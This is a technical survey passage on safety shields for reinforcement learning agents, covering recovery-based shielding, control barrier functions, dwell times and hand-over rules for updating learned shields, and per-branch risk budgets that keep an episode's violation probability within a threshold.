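*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes $k$-stabilizing shields for hardware designs, such as a traffic-light controller that may, through a bug, show green to both roads. The shield corrects an unsafe output at once. It can't tell which correct output was intended, so it keeps track of every state that a correct output could have led to. After an error, the shield may deviate from the design's output for at most $k$ consecutive steps. If a second error occurs during that period,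 the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the safety property but no longer limits its deviations. The synthesis tool tries $k = 1$ first and increases it until a shield exists. For the traffic light, it found a shield with $k = 1$ in a fraction of a second.

The number $k$ limits how long the shield overrides the design, not how long the system spends outside the winning region, because the system as a whole never leaves that region. In a small example from Bloem and colleagues, the design's next output would lead to a state where the following input alone decides whether a violation occurs. The shield has no control over inputs, so it must correct the output before the system reaches that state. When a model update leaves an agent outside the winning region, it is already too late for this correction.

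A guarantee becomes possible if the designers limit what can go wrong. Dallal, Neider and Tabuada (2016), in *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances*, studied games in which a rare disturbance can override the controller's move, without assuming how often this happens. For safety properties, they showed how to compute controllers that withstand as many disturbances as possible. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, extended the method to a much wider range of goals. The resilience of a state is the smallest number of disturbances that can make the controller lose even if it plays as well as possible. A state has resilience 0 if the opponent can win from it without any disturbance. If a disturbance can move the system from a state to one with resilience $k$, the first state has resilience at most $k+1$.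 If the opponent can force the system from a state into one with resilience $k$ by ordinary moves, the first state has resilience at most $k$. The algorithm alternates between these two rules until nothing changes, which takes at most twice as many rounds as there are states.

Every state outside the winning region has resilience 0, but designers can rank these states by treating rare transitions as disturbances instead of ordinary moves. If the delivery robot's slips count as disturbances, the robot can avoid the pit from every other position as long as it doesn't slip. One slip can take it from the ledge to the pit, so the ledge has resilience 1. The ramp has resilience 2, and no number of slips can harm a robot that stays in the hall or the dock. A shield could then guarantee that a robot on the ramp will get back to the winning region unless it slips twice. This ranking needs no probabilities,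 which is an advantage just after an update has put the old ones in doubt, but it treats a slip that happens one time in five the same as one that happens one time in a million.

Disturbances can also help the agent. Neider and colleagues leave for future work how a controller in a lost position could exploit such disturbances. When the probabilities are known, the reach-avoid calculation already accounts for them, because it counts every transition that leads back to the winning region.

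### Recovery with a fixed backup controller

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, base their shield on the agent's ability to return. The agent controls a continuous system with unknown dynamics, bounded random disturbances and noisy sensors. They learn the dynamics from the agent's experience using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

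They assume that a backup controller and an invariant set are available from the start. The backup controller pushes the system towards an equilibrium with a force proportional to its deviation. The invariant set is a region around the equilibrium that the system never leaves under this controller, whatever the disturbances. This region is usually much smaller than the set of states that satisfy the safety constraints, so a shield that confined the agent to it would block a lot of harmless behaviour.

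To give the agent more room, the shield lets the learned policy act in any recoverable state and uses the backup controller everywhere else. A state is recoverable if the agent can take one action chosen by the learned policy, then switch to the backup controller and reach the invariant set within $N$ steps without leaving the safe states. Since disturbances are random, the shield requires this to succeed with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the tolerance at step $t$.

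If a run of $T$ steps starts in the invariant set and the tolerances $\epsilon_t$ sum to $\epsilon$, the probability of any violation is at most $\epsilon$. The proof is by induction. At the start, the backup controller can keep the system in the invariant set. After that, the learned policy acts only when the test confirms that a return is still possible with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$. If the test fails, the backup controller carries out the return that an earlier test certified. Designers can use a constant tolerance $\epsilon/T$ or, if the run has no fixed length, a decreasing series with a finite sum.

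To test a state, the shield predicts the next $N$ steps as a series of ellipsoids that grow with the uncertainty. It then checks that they all lie within the safe states and that the last one lies within the invariant set. Simulating random returns instead would take about 46,000 samples per test at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten control tasks, including balancing a pole, driving a weak car up a hill and steering around obstacles, and averaged the results over five training runs. At the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any task. In seven of the ten, their mean reward was the highest or joint highest among the methods with no violations. The comparison included two predictive shields that knew the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances or noise. Some margins are too small to mean much. In one obstacle task, the reward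 was 4.69 against 4.28, with standard errors around 6. In a version of the pole task that rewards movement, the new method earned 30.7, against 65.1 for the better predictive shield. Two methods that limit violations only on average often earned more reward but also often violated the constraints, and one did so in every test episode of four tasks.

The theoretical bounds, 90% to 99% safety per episode, are looser than these results. They fit a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ per step, but the results caption gives $10^{-5}$.

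Two details weaken even these bounds. The ellipsoids are sized to limit the chance of crossing one flat boundary at one future step, but the theorem requires a limit for the whole return. Over 100 steps, a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ per check could add up to 1% per return. The method also assumes that the predictions are normally distributed. In one obstacle task they failed a normality test at 13 of 21 steps, although with 5,000 samples such a test also detects small departures. The clean record at the end of training suggests that neither detail did much harm in these tasks.

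Violations occurred early in training, when the Gaussian process had too little data to estimate its own errors. The theorem assumes that the model is well calibrated, and updates are most likely to change the set of recoverable states during this early period.

The last task was a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables. The shield allowed up to 100 steps for a return, and it overrode the learned policy at all 1,000 steps of an episode. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright. The verified invariant set was too small to be useful, and Goodall and Belardinelli describe finding larger ones for complex systems as an open problem.

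### When the destination moves

In this design the Gaussian process changes during the run, but the invariant set and the backup controller stay fixed. An update can therefore change which states count as recoverable, but not the set the agent recovers to. If the agent's state fails the test after an update, the backup controller takes over and steers it toward that set, whose safety does not depend on the learned model. *Predictive Semantic Safety*, a paper on robots that use vision to avoid obstacles, describes backup methods as having the same two fixed parts, a prescribed policy and a terminal set that the system never leaves under that policy.

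With a learned shield, the target $W_{\text{new}}$ is itself an estimate, and three parts of the argument fail. First, reaching the target no longer ensures safety afterwards, because that guarantee depends on the same data, which the next update may revise. Second, the induction breaks, because a return certified at one step may end in a state that is no longer in the target at the next. Third, the theorem assumes that the agent starts inside the invariant set and leaves it only with a verified way back, whereas an update can leave the agent outside without one.

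In the ledge example, the robot fails the recovery test at a tolerance of 0.05 and passes only at 0.06, the detour's worst-case risk. The theorem for the whole run no longer applies, and we know only the worst-case risk of a single return.

Designers can give the agent a fixed destination again by steering it to the region of certain safety instead of the threshold region. For the delivery robot this region is the dock and the hall, and new estimates of the slip probabilities cannot shrink it. This also removes the problem with the shelf, because no risk remains once the robot arrives. But it requires a correct list of possible transitions, and in many environments the region is empty because a violation is always possible. Designers can then steer the agent to states well inside the threshold region. If they require a robust value of at most 0.03 when the threshold is 0.05, the next update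 has to add at least 0.02 to the worst case before it leaves the agent outside the region again. The agent may have to travel further and take more risk to reach these states.

### Barrier functions outside the safe set

Control engineers often describe a safe set by a function $h$ that is at most zero inside the set and positive outside. In discrete time, $h$ is a control barrier function if some input keeps $h$ at or below zero from any state in the set, and some input reduces $h$ by a definite amount from any state outside the set but within a larger domain. The first condition makes the set invariant, and the second lets the controller bring the system back from outside.

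Wabersich and Zeilinger construct such a function for the softened planning problem that backs up their predictive safety filter. If plans can break the constraints and are penalized only for the total excess, the system may never return to satisfying them. Suppose the current plan has excesses of 0, 3, 1 and 0 over the next four steps. One step later, the rest of the plan still has a total excess of 4, so the penalty doesn't force any progress.

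They solve this by making the constraints slightly stricter for each step further into the plan. If each step adds 0.1, the excesses of 3 and 1 shrink to 2.9 and 0.9 when the plan moves forward by one step, because each now faces a looser constraint. A separate barrier function at the end of the plan deals with plans that stop short of the terminal set. The quantity that the controller minimises is

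$$h_{\text{PB}}(x) = \min\ \Big(\alpha_f\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \lVert \xi_i \rVert\Big),$$

where $\xi_i$ is the excess at step $i$, $\xi_N$ is the excess at the end of the plan, and $\alpha_f$ is a weight. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for a large enough $\alpha_f$, this is itself a control barrier function. A system that starts within its domain converges to the set where $h_{\text{PB}}$ is zero, which lies inside the original filter's safe set. At each step the controller first computes the smallest excesses and then, within them, picks the input closest to what the learning program proposed.

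This is the strongest guarantee of return in the literature discussed here, but it requires a known, deterministic model and ensures convergence only in the limit, with no deadline. The finite-time barrier functions in *On Resilience Guarantees by Finite-Time Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Hassan, Selvaratnam and Sandberg, 2025) are meant to provide one. Most importantly, the system may break the constraints on its way back, which is acceptable for a car that has drifted over a lane marking but makes the guarantee useless for a robot above a drop.

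An inexact model weakens the guarantee further. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2015), a system subject to disturbances may stay only within a relaxed version of the safe set. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) describes a controller that drives the state back into the safe set whenever its constraints have a solution. Otherwise, it softens the constraints and tries to return the state, without a guarantee of success. If the controller uses up its prediction window, it follows its backup controller from then on and needs a separate procedure to resume normal operation. Simulations suggest that it rarely uses up the window.

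The probability of violation, $V(s)$, cannot serve as a barrier function because, under the safest policy in a known model, it equals the average of $V$ over the next states and so does not fall on average. For example, when the delivery robot goes back from the ramp, its risk of 2.2% falls to zero nine times in ten and rises to 21.7% otherwise.

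## Delaying or spacing out shield switches

Steering and best-effort shields deal with a switch after it happens. Designers usually decide when to switch, so they can also delay a new shield until it does no harm and space out successive switches. The simplest delay is to switch only between episodes, as Brorholt and colleagues do, but a robot that runs for weeks without a break needs a rule for switching during a run.

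### Stable controllers that fail together

Control engineers encountered this problem while studying stability, the tendency of a system to return to rest after a disturbance. Switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each one alone would keep it stable.

Suppose a system has two quantities, $x$ and $y$, that should both be zero. At each step, controller A replaces $x$ by $0.5x + y$ and $y$ by $0.5y$. Controller B does the same with $x$ and $y$ swapped. If only A is used, $y$ halves at every step and both quantities go to zero. But A adds the error in $y$ to $x$, and B adds the error in $x$ to $y$. If the two alternate at every step from $x = y = 1$, the error grows by about 46% every two steps, and $y$ passes 50 after 20 steps. If each controller stays active for at least three steps at a time, the error shrinks to zero regardless of when the switches happen.

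Engineers call this minimum time between switches the dwell time. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that an average is enough. They require the number of switches between any two times $\tau$ and $t$ to satisfy

$$N(\tau,t) \;\le\; N_0 + \frac{t-\tau}{\tau_D},$$

where $\tau_D$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$, the chatter bound, allows for an occasional burst of quick switches. Their proof gives each controller an energy function that shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda_0 t}$ while that controller is active. The functions of different controllers differ by a factor of at most $\mu$, so a switch can multiply the energy $G$ by at most $\mu$. This gives

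$$G(t) \;\le\; \mu^{N(0,t)}\,e^{-2\lambda_0 t}\,G(0) \;\le\; \mu^{N_0}\,e^{-(2\lambda_0 - \ln\mu/\tau_D)\,t}\,G(0),$$

which goes to zero if $\tau_D > \ln\mu/(2\lambda_0)$. For example, if a switch can at most double the energy and the energy halves every five seconds, the switches must be more than five seconds apart on average.

To choose $\tau_D$, the designer must know $\mu$ and $\lambda_0$ for the whole family of controllers. Hespanha and Morse assume a bounded, closed family in which every member has a decay rate of at least $\lambda_0$.

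They apply the result to a supervisor that controls a poorly known process with $m$ candidate models. The supervisor scores each model by its recent prediction errors, and switches only when another model's score is better by a factor of $1+h$. This margin, called hysteresis, prevents switches over trivial differences. It guarantees an average dwell time of

$$\tau_D = \frac{\ln(1+h)}{2\lambda m},$$

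where $\lambda$ sets how fast old errors fade from the scores. Doubling the number of candidates halves the guaranteed interval. When a program learns its models, every update can add a candidate, so $m$ has no limit and the formula guarantees nothing.

### Chattering between two shields

Rapid switching back and forth, or chattering, can also make shields fail. Suppose a robot is midway between two refuges, one four steps to its left and the other four steps to its right. Every step outside a refuge carries a 1% risk of a fall, even if the robot stands still, and the threshold is 5%. Both refuges are in fact safe, but the data on them are borderline. Under each model, only one of them is provably safe, and successive updates alternate between the left and the right. The robot always follows the safest policy of the current shield.

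If the shield stays the same for four steps, the robot reaches a refuge with a $1 - 0.99^4$, or 3.9%, risk of falling on the way. If the shield changes at every step, the robot alternates between left and right and never arrives. The probability that it has fallen is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, after 100 steps, and in the long run a fall is certain.

Every decision in this run stays within the threshold. At the midpoint, the proven risk under the current shield is 3.9%. One step to the left, the next shield sends the robot to the right-hand refuge, five steps away, at a risk of 4.9%. The robot in the corridor with two exits had the same problem because it followed either of two shields at each move. Here the robot follows one shield at a time, but the updates make it combine moves from different shields.

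A dwell time stops the chattering if it is long enough to cover the longest route that a switch can impose. Here that is seven steps, from the position next to one refuge to the other refuge. A dwell time of four steps is enough from the midpoint but not from every position. A robot one step left of the midpoint that must go right for four steps ends up three steps right of it. If the next shield then sends it left for four steps, it is back where it started.

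The idea of giving each controller time to take effect carries over from stability to safety, but the average dwell time does not. A burst of ten quick switches may raise a stable system's energy, but the energy fades once the switching slows. For the robot, ten wasted steps add a 9.6% risk of a fall, and the robot cannot undo a fall. Stability also permits a temporary overshoot. Under controller A alone, $x$ rises from 1 to 1.5 before it shrinks, which would violate a safety limit of 1.2.

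Hespanha and Morse's theorem also assumes that all the controllers drive the system to the same resting point, whereas two shields may steer it to different places. *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)* (2025) covers controllers that each regulate a different set of a system's outputs. If each controller stays active long enough, the system remains within a fixed distance of its reference, but the safe set is invariant only if that distance fits within the safety margin. Longer dwell times reduce the disturbance from switching but cannot make up for incompatible references.

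Spacing out updates during training also gives the agent time to adjust. Brorholt and colleagues saw rewards drop after updates in the ant, sinkhole and gravity well environments, especially after the first, because a very different shield effectively changes the agent's environment. Rewards recovered as the policy adapted. The ant may have earned much less with updates every 250 or 500 episodes because it had too little time to adapt.

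### The hand-over rule

Unlike a dwell time, which depends only on elapsed time, the hand-over rule depends on the agent's state. It keeps the old shield in force until the state lies in both the old and the new winning regions, then switches to the new shield.

For shields that require safety with certainty, this rule preserves the guarantee if both models are sound, meaning that each includes every transition that can really happen. The agent starts in $W_{\text{old}}$, and every action the old shield allows keeps it there as long as that shield is in force. If the switch happens, the agent is in $W_{\text{new}}$ at that moment, and every action the new shield allows keeps it there. Neither region contains a forbidden state, so the agent never enters one.

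The argument extends to any number of updates, since each hand-over leaves the agent inside the new shield's winning region. If a third shield is ready before the second has taken over, the system can skip the second. The proof requires only that the old model be correct before the hand-over and the new one after it. Under the hand-over rule, chattering can waste the agent's time but cannot cause a violation.

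With a nonzero threshold, the rule does not prevent chattering. In the example with two refuges, the midpoint and the positions one step to either side lie in both regions, so the rule permits all the harmful switches. But it does shorten the dwell time the robot needs. When the robot is two steps from the midpoint, the far refuge is six steps away and going there carries a risk of 5.9%, so the rule forbids a switch. The longest route after a switch is then five steps instead of seven, and a dwell time of five steps always gets the robot to a refuge before the next switch.

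Obeying the old shield doesn't ensure that the hand-over ever comes, because the agent may find its rewards in the part of $W_{\text{old}}$ that lies outside $W_{\text{new}}$. To find out whether the agent can force a hand-over, designers can work backwards from the overlap:

$$T_0 = W_{\text{old}} \cap W_{\text{new}}, \qquad T_{k+1} = T_k \cup \{\, s \in W_{\text{old}} : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible successors in } T_k \,\}.$$

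The successors are those in the old model. From a state in $T_k$, the agent can reach the overlap within $k$ steps, using only actions that the old shield allows. No strategy can guarantee a return to the overlap under the new model, but the old model may exclude the transitions that would prevent one.

Suppose the delivery robot's old model includes no slip on the ramp, because the ramp has always been dry. If safety must be certain, the old winning region is the dock, the hall and the ramp. Then it rains, and engineers add a possible slip to the model, which shrinks the region to the dock and the hall. A robot on the ramp is one step from the hand-over, because going back leads to the hall in the old model. If the ramp is still dry, both models are sound and the robot reaches the hall. If the ramp is wet, the old model is wrong and the robot may slip, but going back is still its best action.

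If the agent's state is in none of the sets $T_k$, the environment can postpone the hand-over forever, though it might not. If the overlap is empty, the hand-over will never happen. The agent can then stay under the old shield until the episode ends, or leave both regions for a while and accept the risk.

Designers can also combine the rule with hysteresis. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a controller that switches among several barrier functions when the current one leaves it too little choice of safe inputs. The controller switches only to a function with a margin of at least $\eta_h$ and keeps it until the margin falls to $\eta_l$, where $\eta_h > \eta_l > 0$. The time between switches is then at least $(\eta_h - \eta_l)/(DL)$, where $D$ bounds the speed of the system and $L$ bounds how fast the margin changes with the state.

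A shield could likewise take over only where its robust value is at most 3% and stay active until the value exceeds 5%. But this doesn't guarantee a minimum time between switches, because the robust value can jump in a single step, as it does when the delivery robot slips from the ramp to the ledge.

### Switches that designers can prepare for

If designers know every model that might come next, they can confine the agent to states from which it can cope with any of them. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Constraint Satisfaction in Switched Systems* (Danielson, Bridgeman and Di Cairano, 2018) studies systems that switch without warning between modes, each with its own dynamics and constraints. After entering mode $j$, the system stays in it for at least $d_j$ steps.

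They define switch-robust control invariant sets, one set $C_i$ for each mode $i$. While mode $i$ lasts, the controller can keep the system in $C_i$. If a switch from $i$ to $j$ is possible, the controller can also bring the system from any state in $C_i$ into $C_j$ within $d_j$ steps, under mode $j$'s dynamics and without breaking mode $j$'s constraints. The dwell time therefore gives the system time to reach $C_j$ by the time another switch can occur.

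The computation is the deletion procedure for the winning region with one more test. It starts with all the states that satisfy each mode's constraints and repeats

$$\Omega_i \;\leftarrow\; \Omega_i \,\cap\, \mathrm{Pre}_i(\Omega_i) \,\cap \bigcap_{j \text{ reachable from } i} \mathrm{Pre}_j^{\,d_j}(\Omega_j)$$

until nothing changes. Here $\mathrm{Pre}_i(\Omega)$ contains the states from which the controller can move into $\Omega$ in one step of mode $i$, and $\mathrm{Pre}_j^{\,d_j}(\Omega)$ those from which it can do so in $d_j$ steps of mode $j$. Danielson and colleagues prove that the result is exact. A controller can satisfy the constraints under every admissible sequence of switches if and only if the system starts where it can reach the set for its current mode in the dwell time that remains. If the sets come out empty, no controller can give the guarantee unless the designers restrict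 the switches further.

The guarantee is also impossible if the system can switch directly between modes whose constraints have no state in common. In an example from Danielson and colleagues, a car that must stay in the right lane cannot satisfy a sudden order to be in the left one, so they add a transition mode that permits both lanes and lasts at least 2.4 seconds. When two shields' winning regions do not overlap, designers could similarly insert a temporary shield that enforces a weaker property covering both regions, provided that property is acceptable for as long as the crossing takes.

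To be ready for a sudden switch to the 80 km/h mode, where it is harder to control, the car at 60 km/h has to stay within a smaller set of states than it would if its speed could not change. In simulation, the predictive controller built on such sets kept the car in its lanes, while a standard controller without them tracked the lanes smoothly but broke the constraints.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The number of modes is finite, the designers know each mode's dynamics and constraints exactly, and no other disturbances act on the system. The controller always knows the current mode, the minimum dwell times and which switches can occur. The only things it doesn't know are when future switches will happen and in what order. Lavaei, Hall and colleagues (2021) allow bounded disturbances for linear dynamics in *Constraint Enforcement via Tube-Based MPC Exploiting Switching Restrictions*,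 but they also assume the modes are given.

Designers cannot list a learned shield's modes in advance, because the next model depends on data the agent has not yet collected. They could instead run the same computation on a list of plausible future models, such as the current one with every slip probability raised by a few percentage points. The guarantee would then hold only if the next model were on the list, and a long list would probably leave the sets empty.

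Shield designers are better off in another respect. When the car's speed changes, the controller has to cope with the new dynamics from the first step. A shield update may instead reflect new knowledge about an unchanged environment, and then the old shield can safely stay in force during the wait.

### Replacing controllers in running software

Software engineers also replace controllers while a system runs. They need the new specification only when the update begins, which fits learned shields better. Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes*, define a correct update by four conditions. The old requirements must hold until an event that ends them, and the new requirements must hold from an event that starts them. Separate transition requirements must hold throughout. Once the update has begun, both events must eventually happen. A synthesis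 program searches for a controller that meets all four conditions, whatever the environment does.

The main example is cancer treatment in Danish hospitals. In the old workflow, a doctor prescribes a medicine and signs the prescription, and a nurse either gives the medicine or refuses to trust the prescription. A new regulation forbids prescribing while a patient has unexamined test results. If the hospital moved a patient straight into the matching step of the new workflow, the record would show no outstanding tests, because the old workflow never tracked them. The safe course is to assume results may be waiting and require an examination of them before prescribing. Neither workflow contains this rule, so the designers write it as a transition requirement.

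Shields whose property depends on the past have the same problem. Suppose the old shield for a hot-water tank has no timer, and the new one requires that the valve stay open for at least three seconds. When the new shield takes over with the valve open, it has no record of when the valve opened. If it sets the opening time too early, it may let the valve close too soon. It therefore has to start from the worst case, in which the valve has just opened, and the hand-over test should use that state.

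An update can also interrupt something the old controller had started. In *Live Synthesis*, Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger require the new system to meet any obligation the old one left open, such as a reply that a satellite owes to a base station. The old system's rules otherwise stop applying at the update. If the old shield had the three-second rule and the new one dropped it, a valve that opened one second before the switch would still have to stay open for two more seconds. The paper also distinguishes updates that must be correct after one known history from updates that must be correct at any time. A shield can record the agent's history, so it usually needs only the first kind, which is easier.

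In its simplest form, the hand-over rule waits for the agent to enter the overlap by itself. In *Assured and Correct Dynamic Update of Controllers*, Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues criticise earlier automatic methods for assuming that the running system will eventually reach a state where the update is safe. Their synthesised controller brings the system to such a state. In *Dynamic Update for Synthesized GR(1) Controllers*, Amram, Maoz and colleagues (2022) compute a "bridge-controller" that takes a running system from its old specification to a new one. Their method is sound and complete, so it finds a safe transition whenever one exists.

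These methods replace a controller correctly under the environment models that engineers supply, and they treat the environment as an opponent, without assigning probabilities to its actions. They require both models to be available at the update, which is true of a learned shield, but they also require both to be correct, which is not. The software approach also does not guarantee in advance that a bridge will exist, so a robot in the wrong state may have none.

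### When waiting is dangerous

A serious objection to any delay is that the new data may have revealed a real hazard, and the agent then keeps running into it because a rule tells it to wait. Return to the robot between two refuges, and suppose it is on its way left when an update shows that each step on the left half carries a risk of 5% instead of 1%. The right half is still at 1%, and both refuges are safe. If the new data are right, these are the risks of a fall:

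| Robot's position | Continue left | Turn back and go right |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| One step left | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| Two steps left | 9.8% | 13.3% |
| Three steps left | 5.0% | 17.6% |

At the midpoint, a dwell time that keeps the robot on its old course makes a fall nearly five times as likely. But two steps past the midpoint, the old course is safer even if the new data are entirely right, because turning back means crossing the dangerous stretch again.

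If the engineers are unsure which model is right, the decision one step left of the midpoint depends on how much they trust the new data. Under the old model, the risk is 3.0% for continuing and 4.9% for turning back. Continuing therefore lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points if the old model is right, but raises it by 5.5 points if the new one is. It is the better choice only if the engineers think the new model has less than about a 26% chance of being right.

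The wait should therefore depend on what happened to the old proof. If the proof was lost, the old model may still be correct, and the agent can reasonably wait for the overlap as long as the possible loss is small. If a contradiction involves the transitions on the agent's route, the old proof gives no reason to wait, and the agent should act on the new model from the next step, though this may still mean continuing on the old course, as the table shows. The switch-robust sets of Danielson and colleagues work the same way. Once the mode changes, the controller uses the new dynamics immediately, and the dwell time only postpones the next change.

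Hespanha and Morse give a related reason not to rely on a fixed dwell time. Even the wrong controller must stay active until the time is up, and in a nonlinear system the state can grow without limit before then. For such systems, engineers have mostly used hysteresis, which lets a supervisor switch as soon as the evidence against the current controller is strong enough.

For certain safety, the sets $T_k$ also provide a deadline. If the old model guarantees that the agent can reach the overlap within $k$ steps, but the agent follows the corresponding strategy and has not arrived after $k$ steps, this contradicts the old model, and the agent should stop waiting.

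An exception for contradicted models could bring chattering back, since every surprising observation might trigger a switch. Designers can limit this by discarding a contradicted shield permanently, so the agent never alternates between the same two shields. If the environment changes back, the agent may then have to relearn an old model from new data.

Designers can also require a new shield to pass a test before it replaces the current one. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), a program proposes a new safe set from one batch of data and certifies it with a separate batch. If the certification fails, the current shield stays in force. This should filter out many of the chance fluctuations that cause chattering. But if the rule applied to every update, it would also keep a shield that the new data had contradicted until a replacement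 was certified.

The test suits updates that enlarge the region, since delaying them can reduce reward but cannot leave the agent outside the region. When an update shrinks the region, designers should first check for a contradiction, because a failed certification doesn't make the old shield any safer.

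## Whether a safety guarantee for the whole episode survives

The responses described so far limit the agent's risk from one state onward. Designers usually want an episode guarantee, which bounds the probability of any violation over the whole episode, however many shields the agent uses.

For shields that require safety with certainty, the hand-over rule already gives this guarantee for any number of updates, as long as the agent is in the next shield's winning region at each switch and each model includes every transition that can really happen while its shield is in force.

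If a program learns from data which transitions exist, the second condition holds only with some probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume a known lower limit $p_{\min}$ on the probability of any transition that exists. They conclude that an action has no unseen outcomes once the lower ends of the confidence intervals for its observed outcomes add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$. For an action that has led to the same state in every trial, their formula requires 72 trials if $p_{\min}$ and the interval's error probability are both 0.05. The probability that the episode guarantee holds is the probability that all such conclusions are right.

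The condition on switches can hold by design. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track, although the effect of its brakes depends on two unknown constants. The shield keeps bounds on these constants and derives from them a braking rate $b$ that the train can count on. At position $x$ and speed $v$, the train is in the winning region if

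$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le e.$$

The program replaces a bound only when measurements give a tighter one, so $b$ can only rise. At 20 m/s, a rise from 0.8 to 1 m/s² shortens the stopping distance from 250 to 200 metres, and the winning region grows. Designers must prove for every such shield that tighter bounds never make a safe state unsafe.

Some bounds do loosen during a run. On a track of unknown slope, a measurement becomes less informative as the train moves away from where it was taken. Feng and colleagues' shield for this case calculates the stopping distance with the looser bound that will apply further along the track, so the loosening cannot take the train out of the winning region. The method assumes that the unknown quantities stay fixed, so it would not protect a train whose brakes wear out.

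### Safe shields that add up to an unsafe episode

With a nonzero threshold, the two conditions are no longer enough, even if the model is exact and never changes, as the two-room example from Heck and colleagues shows. The agent starts in $s_0$ and enters room $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.5 each, and the threshold is 0.5. Their program starts from a strict shield that allows only the safest actions, and adds a permission only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the threshold.

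Suppose the program does this at every step for the action the agent has just proposed. If the agent enters $s_1$ and proposes the fatal action, the enlarged shield permits death only in $s_1$. The worst policy it allows has a risk of 0.5, so the program accepts the permission and the agent dies. If the agent enters $s_2$ instead, it has not visited $s_1$ during this run, so the program again starts from the strict shield. The program accepts the fatal action in $s_2$ for the same reason, and the agent dies. Every shield in both runs is safe, but the agent dies with probability 1.

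Each check is correct for the shield it applies to, but the program decides which room may be dangerous too late, after the room has been chosen at random.

Updating the shield only between episodes avoids this. When the agent first proposes the fatal action in $s_1$, the program blocks it and permits it from the next episode on, so the shield is fixed before that episode begins. If the agent then enters $s_2$ and proposes the fatal action there, the program does not permit it, because a second permission would raise the worst risk to 1. The risk in the current episode is therefore at most 0.5, whatever happened in earlier ones.

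The two-room example also shows why no shield can both guarantee a threshold between 0 and 1 and permit every safe policy. In $s_1$, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in $s_2$. If it blocks the fatal action, it interferes with an agent that would have acted safely in $s_2$, whose total risk of 0.5 is acceptable. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, an agent that takes it in both always dies. To cover other thresholds, Heck and colleagues add a random first step to the example, chosen so that the overall risk meets the threshold exactly when the risk in the two rooms is at most one half.

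The best a safe shield can do is divide the allowed risk between the rooms in advance. For any $q$ between 0 and 1, it can let the agent take the fatal action with probability up to $q$ in $s_1$ and up to $1-q$ in $s_2$. The total risk is then at most $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$, which is the most the shield can permit.

One might hope to avoid this choice by keeping a running tally of the risks that the agent has taken. Heck and colleagues define the incurred risk of a run as

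$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q(s_k,a_k) - V(s_k)\bigr),$$

where $h_k$ is the path up to step $k$ and $\Pr(h_k)$ is its probability given the agent's choices. The term in brackets is the risk that action $a_k$ adds to the lowest achievable risk. Their optimistic shield allows an action as long as the tally stays within $p - V(s_0)$. In $s_1$, the fatal action adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which is just within the limit, and the same is true in $s_2$. The optimistic shield therefore allows both. It never blocks a safe policy, but it ensures only that the choices on the observed path are consistent with some safe policy.

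Their pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible on every path it did not take. This shield is safe, but it blocks the fatal action in both rooms.

In one of Heck and colleagues' simulations, an agent serves requests until a battery runs out. Without a shield, a greedy agent violated the safety property with probability 47.9%. An additive tolerance rule, which judges each action locally, did not change this probability at thresholds of 1%, 5% or 20%. A shield extended between episodes reduced it to 1.0%, 4.7% and 6.2% respectively, while allowing 79% to 87% of the agent's choices. This shield needs more memory because it stores histories, and extending it takes longer as episodes get longer.

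### A budget for every branch

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the sharing of risk part of the agent's decision. The agent carries a violation budget $y$, which starts at $p$ or less. With each action $a$, it must also declare a budget $v(s')$ for every state $s'$ that could come next. The declaration has to satisfy

$$v(s') \ge V(s') \ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s') \;\le\; y.$$

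The budget declared for the state that occurs becomes the new $y$. If the agent chooses at random among several actions, the second condition applies to the average over those actions.

The first condition ensures that the agent can always continue within its budget. It also means that a forbidden state has a budget of 1, because $V$ is 1 there. The second condition ensures that the expected budget never grows, provided the true model is in the confidence set. The probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected budget, so it is at most $p$.

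In the two rooms, the agent may declare a budget of 1 for $s_1$ and 0 for $s_2$, or the reverse. It may also declare 0.5 for each and then take the fatal action with probability 0.5. It may not declare 1 for both, because the expected budget would then be 1, which is over the limit. The agent declares both budgets before it knows which room it will enter, and step-by-step updating lacks this safeguard.

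Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent using the shield loses little or no reward compared with any other policy that is safe for the whole set. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the shields Heck and colleagues study use only information about what the agent does on one path, whereas here the agent also makes commitments about the paths it will not take.

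For the delivery robot, the budget puts an end to the repeated trips that a local threshold allows. On the ramp with a budget of 5%, the robot must reserve at least 21.7% for the ledge, where it ends up one time in ten. That leaves

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.1 \times 0.217}{0.9} \approx 0.031$$

for the hall. After a second trip the budget in the hall is about 1.1%, and a third trip needs 2.2%. The robot can therefore count on two trips, with a total risk of 4.3%, whereas thirty trips under the local threshold carried a risk of 48%.

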